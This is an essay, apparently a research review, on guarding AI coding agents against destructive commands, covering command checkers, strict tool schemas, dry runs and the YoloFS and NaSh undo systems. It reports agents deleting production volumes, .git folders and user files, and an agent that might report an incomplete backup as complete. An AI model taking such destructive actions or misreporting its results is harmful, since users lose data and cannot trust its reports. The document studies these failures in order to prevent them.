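Althoubi reports that he confirmed the benchmark's altered commands were invalid using `bash -n` for broken syntax, `which` for missing programs, and help text and manual pages for invalid flags. The checker uses the same three sources, although he describes his method as independent of it. A command that `bash -n` rejected when the benchmark was built will fail `bash -n` again, so the two scores of 100% are weak evidence of the checker's accuracy. Among the valid commands, he kept only those whose programs were installed, so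 the program check could not raise false alarms.

The 91.6% for flags has a similar problem. The checker could extract flags for 91.1% of the programs, and it lets everything through for the rest. Its misses are probably cases where it had no list of flags, so the figure mostly measures how often the checker can read help text. A fairer test would run each altered command in a sandbox and see whether the program rejects it.

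The false alarm rate is better evidence, because the valid commands come from people unconnected with the checker. Some alarms counted as false might still be useful. For example, the backup script in the first section accepts `--delete` as an abbreviation of `--delete-originals`, but the checker would flag the abbreviation because the help text lists only the full name.

For most of the other silent failures described so far, the checker would raise no alarm:

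| Command | Effect | Three checks |
|---|---|---|
| `backup.py --delete` | Deletes the originals | Warning |
| `find . -delete -name '*.tmp'` | Deletes everything | Pass |
| `aws s3 rm s3://bucket/ --recursive --include "*.log"` | Deletes everything in the bucket | Pass |
| `HOME=/tmp/work rm -rf "$HOME"` | Deletes the real home directory | Pass |

Althoubi acknowledges that the checker can't catch a valid command that has a harmful effect. He also tested it on 42 commands that a Claude model had written, but all were valid, so the test couldn't measure how many real mistakes the checker would catch.

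One of his own examples involves a false belief about a flag. He writes that an agent that runs `tar -xf archive.tgz`, without the `z` for gzip compression, gets an error message it can recover from. According to *Using Less Space through Compression*, a chapter of the GNU tar manual, the command works because tar recognises the compression format by itself. The exception is an archive read from a pipe or a tape drive, where tar stops with the message "Archive is compressed. Use -z option".

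Because some scripts ignore `--help` and simply run, the harness should extract the flags in a sandbox.

### How many warnings would be right

Four in five commands in the benchmark are invalid, so nearly every alarm is correct. An agent's commands are mostly valid. If 5% are invalid, then 1,000 commands include 50 invalid and 950 valid ones, and the rates with fewer false alarms give:

- Correct alarms: 0.958 × 50 ≈ 48
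- False alarms: 0.070 × 950 ≈ 67
- Share correct: 48 / (48 + 67) ≈ 42%

| Invalid commands per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (the benchmark) | 766 | 14 | 98% |
| 50 | 48 | 67 | 42% |
| 20 | 19 | 69 | 22% |

With the original 10.0% false alarm rate, the middle row would drop to about 34%.

Even 42% is too high for the flag check alone, because it includes errors that the other two checks catch. If half of the 50 invalid commands have a bad flag, as in the benchmark, the flag check gives about 23 correct warnings and the same 67 false ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings are right. An agent might reasonably start to ignore them.

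The real proportion could be much better or worse, depending on which programs the agent uses. Althoubi limited the number of commands per program, and the false alarms are spread over 95 programs, but real use is far more concentrated. Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025) found in *Caruca* that the ten most common commands made up 86% of uses in a large collection of shell scripts from GitHub. A developer could remove most of the false alarms in work of that kind by correcting the flag lists for ten programs by hand. But one missing flag for `git` might cause a false warning several times a day.

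### Schemas and constrained calls

The schema for an API or tool call lists the permitted arguments, so the harness doesn't need to extract them from help text. It can compare the finished call with the schema and return an error if they don't match. Model providers can also prevent a mismatch while the model is writing the call.

A model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. With constrained sampling, the provider's software first removes every token that could not lead to a valid call. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* has the example of a booking tool with a field called `passengers`, which must be an integer. Without the constraint, the model might write `"two"` or `"2"`. Suppose that after `passengers:` it gives a quotation mark a probability of 0.6, the digit 2 a probability of 0.3 and the digit 3 a probability of 0.1. The software removes the quotation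 mark, which can't begin an integer, and rescales the rest:

- 2: 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%
- 3: 0.1 / 0.4 = 25%

The call will now have the right type, but the constraint doesn't help the agent determine how many people are travelling. Anthropic overstates the guarantee when it writes that the response in strict mode "always contains `passengers: 2`", since the schema also allows 3.

Strict mode guarantees that the tool's name is one of those provided and that the arguments have the names and types in the schema, so the model can't invent arguments the way it can in a shell command. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists some exceptions. The output may not match the schema if the model refuses the request or runs out of tokens, and a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. Anthropic's version also can't enforce a minimum or maximum for a number, while OpenAI's *Structured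 outputs* lists both as supported. A maximum could stop a tool from deleting more than ten files at once.

OpenAI's strict mode also requires the model to fill in every field. A developer can make a field effectively optional by allowing `null`, as OpenAI's *Function calling* explains, but the model still has to write `null`. Requiring a value helps when a library changes its defaults, as pandas did for `observed` between versions 2 and 3. If a pandas tool required a value for `observed` and didn't allow `null`, the result would no longer depend on which version's default the agent remembered.

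A required field can hide a gap in the agent's knowledge. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values to fit the schema when the input is unrelated to it. Without strict mode, an agent that doesn't know which volume to delete might leave out the ID and get an error from the harness. Strict mode prevents the omission, so the agent has to ask first, choose another tool or guess an ID. A wrong ID has the same type as the right one, and the schema doesn't distinguish staging IDs from production IDs, so the PocketOS agent's `volumeDelete` call would have passed.

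These guarantees do little for shell commands, because the schema for a shell tool requires only a string called `command`, which even `rm -rf /` satisfies. A developer could instead define a separate tool for each program, but Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools in a request. OpenAI also lets developers restrict the text itself with a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as a well-formed command, but someone has to write a grammar for each program.

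### Grammars from manual pages

A language model can write the grammars. In *The Command Line GUIde*, Kasibatla, Medleri Hiremath and colleagues (2025) needed a grammar for each command-line program to give it a graphical interface with a button for each flag. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 20 example commands and a grammar from the program's manual page. Agents based on the same model then repaired the grammar until it could parse the examples.

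The researchers tested the grammars for 20 common programs on 8,653 commands posted online. On average, a grammar parsed 89.8% of a program's commands. If the posted commands were valid, using these grammars to check an agent's commands would wrongly reject about one in ten, much like Althoubi's flag lists.

| Program | Commands parsed |
|---|---|
| `xargs` | 100% |
| `grep` | 95.7% |
| `find` | 81.7% |
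| `rsync` | 80.8% |
| `tail` | 64.6% |
| `head` | 52.9% |

`head` and `tail` did badly because of a single flag. `head -8` prints the first eight lines of a file, but the manual pages don't mention this short form. Adding it by hand raised both programs to about 97%. The model struggled with `rsync` because its manual page was so long, and with `find` because it effectively has its own query language. `rsync` and `find` account for many of the traps in the first section, so the grammars are weakest for the programs where an agent most needs a check.

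Kasibatla and colleagues didn't test whether the grammars reject invalid commands, and some probably don't. In the grammar for `split`, for instance, the `--filter` flag mistakenly took in all the flags after it. Even a perfect grammar for `find` would accept `find . -delete -name '*.tmp'`, because the command is well formed.

### Specifications from running the command

To catch that kind of mistake, a checker needs information about what a command does. Lamprou and colleagues built Caruca to collect this information by experiment. A language model first turns the manual page into a list of flags and argument types, such as integer or path. Caruca then generates commands with up to four flags and runs each one in a sandbox where a path may point to a file, an empty directory, a non-empty directory, or nothing. It records which files the command reads and writes, and compares the file system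 before and after.

For `rm`, this means 8,749,056 combinations of command and starting state. The results amount to a much larger version of this table:

| What is at the path | `rm path` | `rm -f path` | `rm -rf path` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file | Deletes it | Deletes it | Deletes it |
| A directory | Error | Error | Deletes it and its contents |
| Nothing | Error | No effect, exit code zero | No effect, exit code zero |

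The lists of flags and types were perfect for 116 of 120 programs and right for 99.7% of individual arguments. They were far more accurate than the grammars in *The Command Line GUIde*, but the two tests differ. Lamprou and colleagues compared their lists with the manual pages, so an undocumented flag like `head -8` would not count as an error.

Caruca's full specifications were correct for 59 of 60 programs. The exception was `git`, which needs a repository to work in. This result is narrow because the researchers compared Caruca's output with specifications that people had written for four existing tools, and most of those specifications concern whether a script can safely run commands in parallel. Only 18 describe effects on the file system, and Caruca got all 18 right.

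One of the four tools is Shseer, which looks for bugs in shell scripts, such as code that might delete a system directory. With Caruca's specifications, it found the bugs in all 12 test scripts written by Shseer's developers. A harness could use the same specifications to work out which paths a command will delete and compare them with the agent's working directory. It would first have to work out the values of variables. For `HOME=/tmp/work rm -rf "$HOME"`, it would have to account for bash inserting the old value of `HOME`. Caruca doesn't vary environment variables in its experiments. Its model of the file system also leaves out links, so it would have missed the problem with the Windows junctions.

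Caruca's 97.8% coverage of the commands in the GitHub scripts also depends on some assumptions. One is that the number of files doesn't change what a command does, which isn't true of `mv` when the destination is missing.

The experiments take time, but they only have to run once for each version of a program. With up to four flags, Caruca finished 80 of the 120 programs within an hour, while 24 took more than a day. With a limit of two flags, it finished 103 within an hour and still covered over 99% of the commands in the scripts. A developer could therefore generate specifications for the most common programs and ship them with a harness.

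### Arguments that make mistakes harder

Developers who control a tool can change its arguments instead of checking them. In December 2024, Schluntz and Zhang of Anthropic recommended this as "poka-yoke", a Japanese manufacturing term for mistake-proofing. Their coding agent kept making mistakes with relative file paths after it changed directories. They changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the model then used it "flawlessly", though they give no figures. Passing an absolute path as a separate argument would also have avoided the Cursor accident, in which the agent had the right path but the command's quoting mangled it.

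OpenAI's guide gives the example of a function `toggle_light(on: bool, off: bool)`. It allows four calls, two of which make no sense because the light can't be both on and off, or neither. With the single argument `on`, both possible calls are valid. The guide also advises developers not to make the model fill in what the program already knows. If a customer has already selected an order, the refund function doesn't need an order number argument, so the model can't get the number wrong. Similarly, a session for work on staging could have a deletion tool that always sets the environment to staging itself.

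If the agent does have to choose, a required scope argument can expose a false belief. Consider this invented call:

`delete_volume(environment="staging", name="bookings-db", id="3d2c42fb-...")`

Requiring the volume's name and environment as well as its ID lets the server catch some of the agent's false beliefs. An agent that wrongly thinks the volume belongs only to staging will write "staging", and the server can refuse the call because the environment doesn't match the ID. The ID alone would identify the volume but give the server nothing to compare it with. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends meaningful names over long technical identifiers because Claude hallucinates less when it works with meaningful names. The guide also suggests error messages that explain how to correct the call, so that the agent's next attempt is better.

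All this depends on the server rejecting unrecognized arguments, which some APIs ignore. Suppose an agent adds `environment="staging"` to a request to delete a volume, but the API has no environment argument. If the API ignores the extra argument, the server deletes the volume everywhere and reports success. OpenAI's strict mode therefore requires schemas to forbid additional fields. On the command line, the developer of the backup script could set `allow_abbrev=False` in argparse so that `--delete` causes an error.

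The other half of Althoubi's study, on code edits, has the best measurements of how much an interface matters. An agent can specify an edit by line number or by quoting the text to replace. Althoubi applied 640 edits to 224 Python files after small changes to the files. When the text had moved by one line, edits by line number silently damaged 99.1% of the files. Edits that quoted the exact text never silently damaged a file, because they failed with an error if the text was missing or appeared more than once.

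Only 17.6% of edits that quoted exact text succeeded on the changed files. Looser matching, which accepts similar text, raised this to 97.7%, but the other 2.3% silently changed the wrong place. For edits that changed two places in a file, silent errors rose to 39%. Althoubi's own method accepts similar text only when one match is clearly better than the next. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but applied only 51% of single edits to changed files. After a refusal, the agent can read the file again and retry.

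## Dry runs, staged changes and undo

The command `aws s3 rm s3://bucket/ --recursive --include "*.log"` passes all three of Althoubi's checks but deletes every file in the bucket. With `--dryrun` added, it only prints the files it would delete. If the list includes photos and invoices, the filter doesn't do what the agent thought. A check of the command's text can find only the kinds of mistake its developer anticipated, but a preview applies the tool's real defaults and filters to the real files, so it can reveal a wrong assumption about defaults or scope that no list of flags would show.

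There are four main ways to observe an effect before it is final. NaSh and YoloFS are research designs described below.

| Method | What happens to the real data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Printed plan | Nothing | `rsync -n` |
| Trial on the server | Nothing, the server works out the result and discards it | `kubectl apply --dry-run=server` |
| Execution on a copy | It changes when the user approves | YoloFS |
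| Real execution with undo | It changes at once, but the old versions remain | NaSh |

### A preview that catches a mistake

Suppose an agent wants to make `/data/tmp/bar` match the folder `src/bar`. `/data/tmp` also holds a database and a folder of reports. The agent adds a slash to the source and runs:

`rsync -avn --delete src/bar/ /data/tmp`

Because of `-n`, rsync changes nothing, but its output includes these lines:

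```
deleting invoices.db
deleting reports/june.csv
deleting reports/
```

The agent expected deletions only inside `bar`, so it can remove the slash, preview again and then run the command without `-n`. The rsync manual recommends a dry run before any use of `--delete`. According to the manual, the itemized list of changes should be the same in the dry run and the real run, apart from system failures and deliberate trickery, and any other difference is a bug.

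A preview is less useful for showing what a command leaves out. Sysax's *rsync dry runs verification*, a software vendor's guide, points out that a corrupted file with an unchanged size and timestamp looks fine in both the dry run and the real run. An agent that thinks rsync compares file contents would have to notice that the file is missing from the dry run's output.

### A file created after the preview

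`git clean` deletes files that Git doesn't track. An agent runs `git clean -n` and gets one line:

`Would remove debug.log`

A moment later, the user saves a new file, `draft.md`, in the same directory. The agent then runs `git clean -f`, which searches for untracked files each time it runs, so it deletes both files. Git has no copy of `draft.md` to restore.

The agent could have limited the command to the file shown in the preview, as in `git clean -f -- debug.log`. This doesn't fully work for folders, because with `-d` Git lists an untracked folder as a single line, such as `Would remove build/`, and the real run deletes any file saved there after the preview along with the rest.

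The preview also has to use the same options as the real command. According to Git's manual, `-x` makes `git clean` also delete files that Git is set to ignore. These often include a `.env` file with passwords. A preview without `-x` doesn't list the ignored files.

Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from a written description, lets users save a plan and apply exactly that plan later. It rejects the saved plan if another Terraform run has changed the recorded state in the meantime, but it may not detect a change that somebody made by hand in the cloud provider's dashboard. The plan is still worth reading, because a small edit to a database's settings can force Terraform to delete the database and create a new one, which the plan marks with "forces replacement".

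### The meanings of `-n`

An agent can be wrong about the preview flag too:

| Command | What `-n` does |
|---|---|
| `rsync -n`, `git clean -n` | Previews the changes |
| `make -n` | Prints the commands, but still runs some of them |
| `git commit -n` | Makes a real commit and skips some checks |
| `grep -n` | Adds line numbers to the search results |

In `grep`, `-n` adds line numbers to the output, as Debian's manual page describes, which does no harm. The worst case is `git commit -n`, which skips the pre-commit and commit-msg hooks. A project can use these scripts to reject a bad commit, such as one that contains a password. An agent that adds `-n` expecting a preview therefore makes a real commit and skips the checks that might have stopped it. The preview flag is `--dry-run`, which `--short` also turns on, so an agent that adds `--short` only to shorten the output unintentionally previews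 the commit instead of creating it.

`make`, which builds programs from a file of recipes, has a subtler trap. According to GNU's manual, `make -n` still runs any recipe line that starts with `+` or contains `$(MAKE)`. The exception exists so that `make` can preview nested builds, which it does by starting another `make` and passing `-n` on to it. But everything else on the line runs for real:

```
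all:
	cd lib && $(MAKE) && rm -f old.a
```

Here `make -n all` previews the build in `lib` and then actually deletes `old.a`.

The built-in help doesn't mention that `make -n` can still run commands. A developer complained in OpenJDK's *JDK 8015647* that `make -n all` "starts building stuff", although the help text says that `-n` only prints commands. When another developer reported a similar problem, the reply from GNU Make (2022) was that the man page is a reminder for people who already know the program, and that the full explanation is in the user manual. An agent that ran `make --help` first would therefore still believe that `-n` only prints commands.

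Other tools spell the flag differently or give it a different meaning. AWS's S3 commands use `--dryrun`, while its commands for virtual machines use `--dry-run`, which only tests whether the account has permission. A script that ignores its arguments will run for real even if the agent passes `--dry-run` or `--help`. Keeping a tested preview command for each common tool in the harness would be safer than letting the agent recall one.

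### A trial on the server

Kubernetes runs software in containers across a group of servers, and `kubectl` is its command-line tool. The `kubectl apply` command sends the API server a file describing the desired setup. It originally offered only a local dry run, which can't apply the server's checks because it doesn't contact the server. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes a newer dry run in which the server fills in the defaults, validates the request, runs it through any plug-ins that check or alter requests, and returns the finished object without storing it.

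Suppose an agent deletes the line `replicas: 5` from a file that it has already applied once, in the belief that Kubernetes will leave the number of copies alone. The file is valid without that line. But the command

`kubectl apply --dry-run=server -o yaml -f web.yaml`

returns an object with `replicas: 1`, because Kubernetes falls back to its default when the line disappears. As Kubernetes notes, merging a change into an existing object can also have surprising results, such as an unexpected order in a list. The companion command `kubectl diff` shows the user how the result would differ from the current setup.

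A dry run could have side effects if, for example, a plug-in updated a counter on every request. *KEP-576*, the design proposal for Kubernetes' server-side dry run, therefore has the server reject a dry run if it would pass through an external plug-in that doesn't support dry runs. That is the right choice, because the agent gets an explicit error instead of a preview that changes something without its knowledge. Plug-ins that do support dry runs make the preview more complete. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* recommends the server-side version because it includes Knative's own defaults and checks.

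However, the dry run ends before any software starts. If the file misspells the name of the program to run, the server will usually accept it, and the mistake will appear only after the real command.

### NaSh: change the files and keep the old versions

Most programs have no dry run, so the alternative is to run the command and make its effects reversible. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shell that takes requests in ordinary English and can undo any command's effects. The paper describes the design but doesn't measure how well it works.

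One of their examples is the request "Delete all log files in the /logs directory". It doesn't specify whether to include subfolders or hidden files, and a user may not notice the wrong interpretation until much later. NaSh would handle such a request in these steps:

1. A language model writes a script, which the user can read and rerun.
2. The script runs in a sandbox. Its changes go straight to the real files, but NaSh first saves the old version of each file in a separate layer for that command.
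3. NaSh uses the layer to produce a summary of every file or folder that the command added, deleted or modified.
4. The user can abort, which restores the old versions, or commit, which discards them and frees the space.

Gyawali and colleagues call the layer an inverse overlay. It lets the user keep working with the changed files and still undo the command days later, as long as there is disk space for the old versions. NaSh could automatically commit the oldest commands when space runs low. An ordinary overlay, which Docker uses, stores the new versions separately and leaves the originals alone, so other programs can't see the changes until the user commits them, after which they can't be undone.

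Undoing a command can conflict with later changes. If a command deletes `thesis.doc` and the user then writes a new `thesis.doc`, restoring the old file would destroy the new one. NaSh would give each file a version number so it could detect the conflict and prompt the user. Dependencies between commands are harder to handle. If one command installs a package and the next installs another that needs it, undoing only the first leaves a broken system, even though the two commands may not have changed any of the same files.

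### YoloFS: stage the changes and let the agent look

Zhong and colleagues, whose 290 reports of file misuse appeared earlier, built a filesystem called YoloFS that works the other way round. It sits between the agent and the real files and holds back every change until the user approves it. Take the misplaced `-delete` from the first section:

`find . -delete -name '*.tmp'`

1. YoloFS marks every file in the folder as deleted in the agent's view. The real files stay where they are.
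2. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, modified or deleted.
3. The agent finds `thesis.doc` on the list, returns to the previous snapshot, and runs the command with the name test first.
4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the net changes, which are now only the deleted `.tmp` files. The user can commit them, abort the whole session, or leave the changes staged for later. The agent can't commit anything itself.

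When the agent modifies a file, YoloFS copies it to a separate store and lets the agent change the copy. A journal records each change and what it replaced. Going back to a snapshot doesn't erase the journal, so an agent that goes back by mistake can go forward again, and the user can inspect the changes it abandoned.

A snapshot can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS controls reads with rules for each path. By default, it asks the user before a command accesses the home directory. The prompt shows the path and the operation, as in "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?", and YoloFS denies access if nobody answers in time. In the `$HOME` accidents, a prompt like this would have shown the user which directory the command was actually trying to access, regardless of the quoting or variables involved.

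Gyawali and colleagues describe a drawback of the staged copy, which is that programs outside YoloFS don't see the agent's work until the commit. The staged copy also has a version of the `git clean` problem. The paper describes the commit as replacing the real file with the agent's version, so if the user has edited the real file in the meantime, that edit would presumably be lost.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

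To test YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command also does damage. In one, a code formatter deletes the documentation, and in another, a linter deletes source files. Some of the commands are readable scripts, and others are compiled programs without source code. Nobody told the agents to look out for damage.

| Harness | Result on the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
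| Claude Code with YoloFS | The agent undid the damage in 8 and accepted it in 3 |
| Claude Code | Damage in 10, asked the user in 1 |
| Copilot | Damage in 10, asked the user in 1 |
| Gemini CLI | Damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 |

Codex asked for permission because its sandbox had blocked the command. The request showed the command but not its hidden effect, so it's unclear how many users would have refused.

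In one of the three failures with YoloFS, a script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. In the other two, the agent read the overwritten settings files and decided the command was supposed to produce the new contents. YoloFS still held all three sets of changes for review, so a user could have rejected them. But the experiment used an automatic driver in place of a user, so it didn't test whether people would reject them.

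The 8 out of 11 result may be too optimistic for real work. The researchers kept the projects to between 10 and 41 lines of code so that surprises would be easy to spot, and they planted the damage in somebody else's program. An agent may find damage less surprising when its own false belief caused it. For example, an agent that believes `--delete` should clear out a folder won't be surprised by a list of deletions.

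On 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or searching, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It had to wait for the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. These counts don't include the final review, which could take longer than answering all the questions it replaces if the agent has changed hundreds of files.

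YoloFS slows file operations only slightly. Reading and writing a large file was at most 2% slower than on Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. In a longer test that included building the Linux kernel, the only added time was 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS, Linux's own overlay system, was 18% slower than YoloFS in that test and couldn't create more than about 50 snapshots. But YoloFS runs only on Linux, so it would not have helped with the lost Windows drives.

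Existing harnesses offer much less. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhong and colleagues compared how six of them undo changes. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot could reverse only edits made with their built-in tools, but shell commands caused 65% of the damage in the paper's reports. OpenCode and Gemini CLI kept a hidden Git copy, and Codex had no undo. A project's own Git repository can't restore everything either, because Git normally leaves out ignored files and anything outside the project, and an agent can delete the `.git` folder, as happened in the junction case.

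### Reading back, and deleting less

Without such a filesystem, an agent can still read the result back after each write. This is most useful before an irreversible step, so an agent that moves files to another disk by copying them and then deleting the originals should compare the two folders before deleting anything. rsync's `--remove-source-files` option does a version of this. It deletes an original only after copying it successfully, and it keeps the original and reports an error if the file's size or timestamp changed during the transfer.

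Reading back can miss changes that the YoloFS summary would show, because an agent checks only where it expects a change. After uploading a picture, it might confirm that the picture arrived and never look at the `.git` folder that was uploaded with it. The agent also needs to know what success looks like. The Railway customer didn't, and kept deleting a volume that was already deleted.

Soft deletion makes fewer demands on the agent, because it moves things out of the way and removes them later. Railway's 48-hour window is one example, and rsync can do something similar:

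`rsync -av --delete --backup --backup-dir=/data/removed src/bar/ /data/tmp`

This command still has the wrong slash, but rsync moves `invoices.db` to `/data/removed`, so the user can restore it. The folder should have a new name for each run, because otherwise a later backup of the same file can replace the earlier one. The option `--max-delete=10` also limits the damage, though rsync still deletes up to ten files before it skips the remaining deletions and reports an error.

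### What nobody can take back

All of these methods work best on local files. Any email a script sends is real, even when the script is working on a staged copy of its files. YoloFS doesn't control requests to other machines, so it would have let the PocketOS agent's `curl` command through. It probably would also have let the agent read the token without asking if the file was inside the project, where reading needs no permission.

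NaSh would block network access unless the user allowed it. Gyawali and colleagues suggest asking the user before calling an outside service and including an explanation from the service's documentation. For `volumeDelete`, that explanation would probably not have revealed that the volume held production data.

They also propose that services offer an "undo" for each call and return its conditions, such as a deadline, along with the call's result. If one service calls several others, the earliest deadline would apply to the whole operation. Some actions would be only partly reversible. For example, a cloud provider might let a customer shut down a hundred servers that an agent had started by mistake, but still charge for the hour they ran. Other actions couldn't be undone at all, such as leaking a password, which the owner would then have to replace.

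A preview also fails if the reader misunderstands it. *Question/comment about -n (dry run) flag of rsync* (raf, 2020) quotes a thread in which a daily rsync user describes repeatedly puzzling over copies that had never happened, until he remembered that he had left `-n` in the command. The output looked to him like that of a real run. With `-v`, rsync prints "(DRY RUN)" at the end of its summary. An agent that keeps only the first 20 lines of output to save space would miss that label and any deletions listed further down, and might report that the backup was complete.
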